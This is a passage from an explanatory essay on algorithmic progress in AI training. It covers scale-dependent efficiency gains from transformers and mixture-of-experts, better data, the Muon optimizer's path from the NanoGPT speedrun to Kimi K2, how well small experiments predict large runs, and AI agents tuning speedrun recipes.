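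Narrow rules also allow small networks. The Generals.io network has 15 million parameters. For each decision, it processes 66 tokens, most of which describe small squares of the map, and this takes about 2 × 10^9 operations. A language model with 100 billion parameters uses about 100 times as many operations to produce a single token, and it may need thousands of tokens to solve one problem.

Some language tasks do resemble games. A proof checker can determine with certainty whether a proof is valid, and tests can show whether a program gives the right outputs. A model can therefore learn from its own attempts at these tasks, much as AlphaZero did. But it must first be able to interpret the problem, so today's systems start from a pretrained model, which takes a lot of compute to train.

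Most language tasks have no exact simulator. Nobody can simulate millions of medical consultations or business negotiations and know for certain how each would have turned out with real people. A general model also needs a lot of knowledge about the world, which self-play can't supply. Developers with the most compute are still competing hard in language, and their general models are now learning unfamiliar games too, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A record set with little compute therefore seems much more likely in a narrow area with exact checking, such as formal proof, than across the wide range of tasks expected of a frontier model.

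## Whether efficiency gains themselves depend on scale

Better methods help small developers most if they save the same proportion of compute at every budget. A 50-fold saving would then let a developer with $2 million do what used to cost $100 million. If the saving grows with the budget, the same developer gets only part of it, and judging by progress on large models would overstate what small ones can now do.

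The best-known estimate of progress in language models assumed that the compute saving was the same at every budget. Later experiments suggest that much of the saving depends on the budget.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Because the models differed in size and training data, they fitted a scaling law that also includes time:

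L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extending a trend of roughly that speed from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Later papers usually describe this as the gain since 2012. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and did not see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models.

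The formula can't represent efficiency gains that vary with scale, because g and h are the same for models of every size. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which α and β changed over time, which would make the gains depend on scale. These fitted nearly as well, so the historical data couldn't show whether the gains depend on scale.

Earlier work on image recognition hinted that efficiency gains depend on scale. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to label 60 per cent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 6.7 months for 80 per cent and about every three weeks for 88 per cent. Higher accuracy takes more compute, so this pattern would appear if efficiency gains grew with scale. But progress will also look fast towards any target that only the newest networks can reach.

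Another problem is that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are (Whitfill, 2025, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*). A company with better methods may be able to beat its rivals with less data. If this is common, the fitted formula will understate how useful data is and overstate how fast methods improved. Controlled experiments had put the data exponent, β, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. In Whitfill's simplified model, which ignores model size, this gap would mean that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress ninefold, and that the halving time was about six years instead of eight months.

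Whitfill calls this only a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also run the other way, because companies with the most data may also have the best methods. In simulations with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 93 per cent when better methods were paired with less data and 16.5 per cent when they were paired with more. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses how much compute each method gets.

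### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a model to see what it contributes. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older parts one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saved by the newer choice |
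|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main computation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW training algorithm | SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

The gains were small, and together they saved less compute than multiplying them predicted. For four updates to a transformer like the 2017 original, the predicted saving was 3.55-fold, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33-fold, and a comparison of individual training runs showed 2.7-fold. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted saving was 21.7-fold and the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

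Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car analogy. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so that swap would overstate how much better the modern engine is. Similarly, replacing one part of a modern transformer can exaggerate how much that part contributed to progress.

Including rough estimates from other research for the gains from better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76-fold. That is about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold estimate.

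### How the transformer's advantage grows

The missing gains might appear only in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly.

The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

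The fitted curves show how the gain grows. The LSTM's removable loss is 39.7 × C^(−0.067) and the transformer's is 86.2 × C^(−0.093). If f is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, a transformer with compute C/f matches an LSTM with compute C:

86.2 × (C/f)^(−0.093) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Solving for f gives

f = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

The gain therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

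| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 93 |
| 10^22 | 340 |
| 10^24 | 1,200 |

Only the first row or two are near the budgets in the experiments. If we extend the curves downwards, the LSTM would be better only below about 10^13 FLOP, which is far too little to train a useful language model. So the transformer helps developers at every realistic budget, but helps those with large budgets much more.

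The smaller refinements, by contrast, seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any budget. The old and modern transformers had similar exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, and replacing AdamW with SGD hardly changed the slope.

### Dividing compute between size and data

The other scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues identify came from correcting how developers divided compute between making the model larger and training it on more text, and it required no new network design.

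Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow about equally, roughly 3.2-fold each. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their rule to small models and hadn't counted all the parameters.

The two rules give similar results at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues worked, but diverge at larger scales. If the Chinchilla study's formula for loss is right, Gundlach and colleagues' calculation gives a compute saving of 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. Nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

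### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total efficiency gain over an LSTM at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The trend in compute for notable models had reached that level in 2023, though the largest training runs used much more. They extrapolated that, at that budget, the move to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction improved it 3.7-fold. Improvements that they treated as equally useful at every scale contributed another 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives a total gain of 3,360-fold.

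Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. The two scale-dependent gains multiply to 1,309, which is 88 per cent of the total of 3,360 on a log scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times that total. The difference could come from better data or tokenizers, unmeasured innovations, errors in the exponents, or an overestimate by Ho and colleagues.

At 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the decade. Moore's law would have improved hardware about 32-fold in that time, so developers of very small models may have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

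Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on which older method is used for comparison. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency relative to LSTMs will appear to rise even if the method never improves, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts transformers would show efficiency growth of about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers.

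### Weak points in the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate extends their curves by at least four powers of ten. Modest differences in the exponents therefore greatly alter the estimated total gain. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across the whole range Gundlach and colleagues tested, so their importance is more certain than the size of the total.

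The LSTM curve is less certain than the transformer curve because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a standard technique for preventing overfitting. Better settings for large LSTMs might reduce the transformer's advantage further. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that longer passages may favour transformers.

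The transformer's gain at 2017 budgets is 77-fold in the current version of the paper. Some commentary still quotes the 91-fold figure from an earlier version.

Ho and colleagues estimate a much smaller gain from the transformer using historical data, 7.2-fold at 10^25 FLOP (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7) and 6.6-fold at 10^22. These estimates compare transformers with a mixture of older designs, and their method barely allows the gain to vary with scale. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the gain grows, but the disagreement is another reason to be cautious about the 352-fold extrapolation.

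### Does a scale-dependent gain need large experiments?

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a stronger conclusion in an earlier study, which he described for Epoch AI in 2025. The team divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help even small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help little until models are large. On a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, three compute-independent improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The team estimated from published research that the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain.

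Josephson concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Readers objected that the study's three largest advances (the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention) had all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP or less. This agrees with Barnett's estimate for the transformer paper. Later versions of these methods may have needed larger tests than the original ideas did.

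Readers also criticised the experiments. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method the team tested, and it showed no benefit in training loss. But its purpose is to save memory when a trained model runs, and the team didn't measure that saving. Researchers can also calculate the saving for a large model with simple arithmetic, without training the model.

These objections seem right. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relied partly on published research rather than on tests at several scales, and a test at a single model size can't show whether a gain grows. The case for scale-dependent gains therefore rests mainly on experiments like those by Gundlach and colleagues. A gain can also grow with compute and still be obvious in a small experiment, as the transformer's was, so scale-dependent gains don't imply that only large developers can find new methods.

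### Mixture-of-experts models

Researchers disagree about how much compute mixture-of-experts models save. In a "dense" transformer, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters with little extra computation per token.

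At first, the advantage seemed to shrink with scale. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models with up to 512 experts. Experts helped at every model size they tried, but less as the models grew.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite and explained why. Clark and colleagues had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, so their larger models had too little text for their size. Mixture-of-experts models need more training text than dense ones to do well. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the amount of text with model size and also varied the size of the experts, their fitted curves gave a 20-fold compute saving at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10^25.

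*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) combined the two findings in a single formula, using more than 280 training runs. The advantage of experts shrinks as the model grows if the amount of text is fixed, but it increases with the amount of text if the model size is fixed. When developers choose both to suit their compute budget, the second effect is larger, so the saving increases with scale.

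The most direct large test comes from the Chinese company Ant Group. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models, mostly on small compute budgets, and predicted a compute saving of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token. It used about a seventh of the compute of a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, and performed slightly better.

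Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, assume a twofold saving at every scale, based on older comparisons. Their total would rise from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold with Tian and colleagues' figure, although the more efficient designs came too late to count towards progress up to 2023. Forethought cites these conflicting estimates as a reason to think that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale.

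The newer studies disagree more about the size of the saving than about how fast it grows. In Krajewski and colleagues' estimates, it rises by about 15 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. Tian and colleagues' formula gives about 26 per cent for a model that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 90 per cent, so the saving from mixture-of-experts models depends much less on scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when extra experts may mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents.

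Small developers may have trouble using even the compute savings available at their budget, because a mixture-of-experts model has to hold all its experts in memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that, at a training budget of 10^23 FLOP, a dense model is best if it must run on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while a model with at least 32 experts is best for a server with eight H100s.

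### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of text, so their experiments leave out improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured data improvements separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The collections began with OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ended with much larger and more carefully filtered web collections.

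They then trained different combinations, such as an old recipe on new text, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different text collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These improvements were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two factors gives a total reduction of about 44-fold in six years, so the compute needed halved about every 13 months.

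This is consistent with the finding that the transformer was the largest source of progress, because Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The modest 3.7-fold gain they found from later recipes fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most refinements to the transformer save little compute in small models.

Patel and Han argue that compute savings are the wrong way to judge model research, because much of that research made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and training runs grow, chips run out of memory, and the signals that adjust the parameters can explode or vanish. Better normalisation keeps training stable, and FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation, reduces the time and memory it takes. These solutions add little to a small model without these problems, but a large model might be impossible to train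 without them. A compute-equivalent gain can't measure this benefit, since the old method may not work at the larger scale with any amount of compute.

The gains from better data may shrink in larger models. Larger models have more spare capacity, so they can learn from more of the low-quality text that filters remove. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text eventually gave better results than filtered text, which supports this concern. Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the gains, because some recent filters select text that improves those scores.

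Progress looks even faster when measured at a fixed, modest target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a halving about every nine months, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. However, training time also falls when better software keeps chips busier, which doesn't reduce the number of operations. Even so, the figure makes it hard to argue that developers with little compute have gained almost nothing.

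### Who gains, and at what budget

At 10^19 FLOP or less, the recent gains come mainly from better data. A 44-fold saving over six years cuts the cost of a $1,000 training run to about $23, which is enough for a small developer to notice. At around 10^22 FLOP, efficiency may have improved by a factor of thousands since LSTMs, mostly because of the transformer. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at 10^26 FLOP, which would require spending millions of dollars to train an obsolete design.

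Scale-dependent gains also widen the lead of whoever has the most compute. If one developer has ten times another's compute and both use LSTMs, the smaller developer's removable loss is about 17 per cent higher than the larger one's. The gap grows to about 24 per cent if both switch to transformers. Both developers' models get much better, but the larger developer's improve more.

This makes it less likely that a small developer could reach the top just by adopting widely known methods. Small developers could still eventually get close on measures that have a limit. Fogelson and colleagues show that a steeper scaling curve has the same effect in their model as faster growth in compute, so their convergence results don't change.

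The transformer fits the third view best. It was already much better than an LSTM in small experiments, and its advantage grew as others used more compute. If a future method follows the same path, a larger developer that learns of it will gain more from it than its inventors did.

Progress may have favoured large compute budgets partly because researchers were looking for methods that worked well with them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers who expected more compute every year had little reason to search for methods that suited a fixed budget. The past pattern may therefore reflect what people tried more than what is possible with little compute.

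It is also unclear whether the pattern extends beyond pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one capability score and estimates how that score rises with compute among models that share a training recipe. It then applies the same slope to all models and counts the remaining differences as algorithmic progress, so it can't detect a change in the slope.

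The gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale to some extent, according to Forethought, because a model has to solve some problems before anyone can reward it. Small models also seem to stop improving sooner. But nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute. If it grows strongly with scale, a small developer's best option may be to start from a large open-weight model, whose pretraining somebody else has already paid for.

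## How well small experiments predict large training runs

Developers have to choose the methods for a large training run before they know how well those methods will work at that size. They rely mostly on small experiments, which are useful only if the methods that work best at small scale usually work best at large scale too. The best-documented case is the training algorithm Muon. Less than a year after competitors used it in a public race to train a tiny model, developers used it to train a model with about a trillion parameters.

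### What an optimizer does

At each training step, software calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the loss. These numbers make up the gradient, and the optimizer is the rule that uses them to update the parameters. AdamW, the standard optimizer for years, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large or erratic.

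AdamW treats every parameter separately, but most of a transformer's parameters belong to large matrices. A proposed change to a matrix is a sum of separate patterns, and a few of these are usually much stronger than the rest and dominate what the model learns. Muon makes all the patterns roughly equal in strength, so the model also learns from the weaker ones.

Finding the patterns exactly would be slow. Muon instead applies a formula five times, which changes each strength x to

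3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

For example, strengths of 1 and 0.1 end up at about 0.70 and 0.71. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications and additions, which GPUs do very quickly.

### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on eight H100s, and the fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text holds the record. The time fell from 45 minutes at the start to three minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, as Larry Dial recounts in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that length costs about 60 cents, so contestants can afford to test many ideas.

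Training was 35 per cent faster with Muon than with AdamW in the speedrun, and about 25 per cent faster for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, according to the PyTorch machine-learning project.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then tried Muon on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gain shrank as the model size and the amount of text increased. Some parameters grew too large for the chips' 16-bit number format to represent precisely enough. The researchers added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and rescaled Muon's updates to the parameters so that matrices of different shapes would learn at similar rates. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay finished ahead of both the original and AdamW.

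Speedrun contestants would have had no reason to add weight decay. Varun Srivastava, who has set several speedrun records as varunneal, writes that weight decay did more harm than good at that scale, although a more selective version later helped. The contestants had found a good idea, but the version that suited the speedrun had to be fixed before anyone could scale it up.

With both changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52 per cent of the compute in models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. But Liu and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that this advantage shrinks with scale:

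Muon: L(C) = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: L(C) = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

The compute-equivalent gain is about 2.09 × C^(−0.037), where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. It falls from 2.2 for the smallest model tested to 2.0 for the largest.

Moonshot later trained Moonlight, with 16 billion parameters, and then Kimi K2, with about a trillion. K2 activates 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 500,000 times the compute of the original 45-minute run. Extrapolating the curves to K2's budget gives a gain of 1.4, but because the exponents are rounded, the gain could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.7 even without other sources of error.

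Larger models needed further changes to Muon. Training with it can cause attention scores, which determine how much each token influences the others, to grow out of control. K2 used a variant of Muon that shrinks the relevant parameters whenever a score passes a limit, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model that needed the same change.

Muon also needs each whole matrix in one place, while large training runs split matrices across many chips. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical estimate that Muon would add only 0.5 per cent to the computation for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, but the software available at the time made many chips repeat the same calculation, so the actual overhead would have been higher. The Motif developers avoided this by assigning each matrix to a single chip. A two-minute run on eight GPUs would not reveal any of these problems.

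| Model size | Reported gain over AdamW | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million (speedrun) | 35% faster | PyTorch |
| 0.4–1.5 billion | Same loss with 52% of the compute | Liu and colleagues |
| 1.5 billion | About 25% faster | PyTorch |
| 30 and 72 billion (3 and 8 billion active) | Equal or better benchmark scores | *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* |
| About 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | No published comparison | – |

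*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) made the comparison at 30 and 72 billion parameters, in tests that used up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon's scores kept improving as the researchers increased the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each change to its parameters), while AdamW's did not. Larger batches let a developer use more chips at once, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch is mostly wasted. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, also found that Muon handles large batches better than AdamW. A developer with tens of thousands of chips might therefore prefer Muon even if it saved very little compute.

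Nobody has trained Kimi K2 a second time with AdamW, so we don't know how much Muon helped. Muon's use in K2 and in Zhipu AI's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 shows that it works at that scale and that two competent developers thought it worth using.

### Optimizers whose gains faded

Many other optimizers looked just as promising in small tests. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists nine methods, including Muon, whose developers claimed they trained models at least twice as fast as AdamW. The paper compares ten alternatives, including Muon, with a carefully tuned AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

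None of the alternative optimizers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the claimed gain came from poor settings for AdamW. Several studies had used the GPT-3 recipe as their baseline, and at 100 million parameters, improving just its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Developers who tuned their own optimizer but not AdamW could therefore have measured a twofold speedup even if their optimizer was no better.

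One of the nine, Sophia, gave no significant speed-up in models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Its developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but they used software that didn't fully shuffle the training text. AdamW's best learning rate was much lower with that software than with fully shuffled text.

The real gains also shrank as models grew. The best optimizers, including Muon, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the speedup no longer improved benchmark results, with AdamW averaging 67.2 per cent and Muon 67.0. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 training runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if both were trained on the amount of text the Chinchilla study recommends.

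Later tests on 30- and 72-billion-parameter models make that prediction look too pessimistic. They don't refute it, because those models trained on far more text per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had already found that Muon's advantage grows with the amount of text. The disagreement with Moonshot is harder to explain. Wen and colleagues suspect weak baselines in general, but Liu and colleagues had searched for good AdamW settings and then reused them for Muon, which should have favoured AdamW if anything.

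Hardware can also affect how optimizers rank. Another benchmark from 2025 put AdEMAMix and Mars ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. That benchmark seems to have been run on one to eight GPUs, for which small batches work well, while Wen and colleagues used larger batches on 128 of Google's chips. A laboratory planning a run on thousands of chips should probably give more weight to tests with larger batches.

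Judging a method before training ends is also risky. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as this happens. Someone who stopped both runs halfway to save compute could pick the worse optimizer.

Jordan gave a related reason for not writing a formal paper about Muon. He saw no relationship between good-looking results in a paper and whether an optimizer works, and wrote, "I only trust speedruns." Competitors in a speedrun have every reason to tune the existing method, so a new optimizer has to beat a strong baseline. This addresses the bad comparisons Wen and colleagues found, but the gains may still shrink in larger models.

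### Architectures and data

Researchers had seen similar problems with changes to the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published modifications in one codebase. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and most of those that did were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. The published gains had often depended on details of the original experiments.

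Yi Tay and colleagues then compared ten designs at several sizes in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best design could change with scale. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, beat the ordinary transformer in small models but not in larger ones. These studies are old, and developers have since adopted several modifications, but the results show why a small improvement to an architecture needs testing at more than one size.

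Small experiments seem to do better at comparing training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model three times with different random starting points, though at most sizes they stopped the second and third runs early. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark results in a small model also did so at 1 billion parameters.

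Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection of training data in about 80 per cent of pairs, where guessing would have got 50 per cent. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so this method got roughly 60 wrong. Some of these mistakes are probably harmless, because the two collections are almost equally good. Even at 1 billion parameters, repeating a run with a different random start could change accuracy by around two percentage points.

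Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the results at one size. Each extra size uses compute, and extrapolation can magnify small errors. But ranking at one size works only if the order holds as models grow, and it can't show that two curves are about to cross, as in the invented example earlier. The jump in compute to the 1-billion-parameter models was also only about 44-fold by the usual formula. Going from those models to GPT-6 Astra would take a further increase of more than a million-fold.

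How the small models were scored mattered a lot. A small model may get nearly every hard question wrong but still give the right answer a slightly higher probability after training on better text. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models on the probability of the right answer, they could predict more than 80 per cent of the comparisons on five benchmarks, including two programming tests, with 0.01 per cent of the target compute. Other benchmarks were hard to predict at any smaller scale.

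A ranking of data filtering methods can hold for a long time as compute grows, then reverse. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered web text was the worst of six options at low compute and the best at high compute. The reversal came sooner in larger models but later when there was more text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat a standard filtered version after about one pass through a 670-million-token collection, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token collection.

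Large models may even learn from text that looks useless. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words shuffled to the training data. This improved a model with 330 million parameters, given enough training, but made one with 15 million parameters worse. They suggest that the shuffled documents still show which words occur together.

Filtering seems worthwhile for now. *TBDFiltering* (2026) found that a new filter significantly improved results on eight tasks for models trained on 172 billion tokens, compared with a random sample of the same web text. If the projected reversal near 10^30 FLOP is correct, a developer who chose filtered text because of small experiments would be right at any budget likely in the next few years. But the best filter may well become less strict as compute grows, so developers should keep retesting how strictly to filter.

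### How laboratories choose what to scale

Laboratories deal with these problems by testing in stages. They usually start with one small model size and change only the thing they want to test. They then try the changes that worked on a series of larger models, often called a ladder, and fit a curve to predict the result of the full run. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open OLMo models, has a program that chooses the batch size and learning rate for each model in its ladder. One formula predicts loss from compute, and a second, S-shaped formula predicts benchmark accuracy from loss.

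Good settings can be easier to predict than a method's advantage. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for the best settings on models of up to about half a billion parameters, then fitted formulas for how those settings change with model size and amount of training text. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best a full search could find.

Researchers can learn some things only by doing the large training run. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that changes that help at small scale can hurt at larger scale, and that you never really know whether a trend will hold. Researchers therefore have to combine the trend lines with their own judgment about what is likely to matter.

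*No Second Run* (2026), from a new Chinese team at SII and Xinxu AI, gives an unusually detailed account of such a run. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 11.8 trillion tokens. They argue that using a ladder means assuming that only scale changes, whereas in a real project the data, software and settings also change along the way. A small study that included all these changes together could cost as much as the run it was meant to make safer.

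The team ran two full-size pilots to find faults rather than to predict the final score, stopping them after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. In the second pilot, two layers were sending far too many tokens to some experts, while the average over all layers looked normal. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team changed many things between runs, so we can't tell which changes helped. The pilots also took a lot of compute, together using about a third as many tokens as the main run.

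The team found another weakness in the usual tests, which was that the best model after pretraining wasn't always the best after further training. They therefore gave intermediate versions a small amount of extra training before comparing them. This weakness matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, because a method that lowers pretraining loss could still produce a model that improves less in later training.

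### AI agents on the speedrun

Finding small-scale gains is also becoming much easier, because AI agents can now do a lot of the work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company had two agents work on a version of the speedrun for two weeks. Contestants in this version try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, and they can change the optimizer and its settings but not the model or the data. The agents made about 10,000 runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60 steps.

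The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but relied on new human records for ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they couldn't improve on the baseline. They also tended to keep adding changes without checking whether earlier ones still helped. Removing changes that had become harmful improved one record by about 20 steps.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reported a larger test, with 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the best human entry took 2,600. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days and 811 experiments, closing 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. The next-best model closed 53.6 per cent.

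Luck affected these scores, and two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. To limit lucky records, it required the average loss over eight fixed random starts to beat the target by a set margin. The strongest agents retested borderline ideas and returned to rejected ones after other parts of the recipe had changed. Weaker agents often dropped an idea after one bad run or a bug in their own code.

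None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect doubts that methods from this kind of speedrun would necessarily scale. Counting steps also ignores how much computation each step takes. Still, the experiments were cheap. GPU time for the best run would cost about $3,300 at $2 per chip-hour, excluding the cost of running the agent. For comparison, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, so agents can probably do better now.

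If small gains become plentiful, the hard part will be choosing which ones to test at large scale. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate methods, of which 100 would work at scale, and its small experiments correctly predict whether a method will work 80 per cent of the time. Then 80 good methods and 180 bad ones will pass. If the laboratory can run 20 large tests and picks at random from the methods that passed, it will find about six good ones.

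If agents supply 10,000 candidates of the same average quality, ten times as many will pass, but the laboratory will still find only about six good ones in 20 large tests. If the small experiments were right 95 per cent of the time instead, it would find about 14. The laboratory could also test only the candidates with the largest apparent gains, but this tends to favour lucky results and comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. Better filtering therefore becomes more valuable to a laboratory as agents produce more candidates.

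### Hits, false alarms and misses

| Outcome | Method | Small experiments | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
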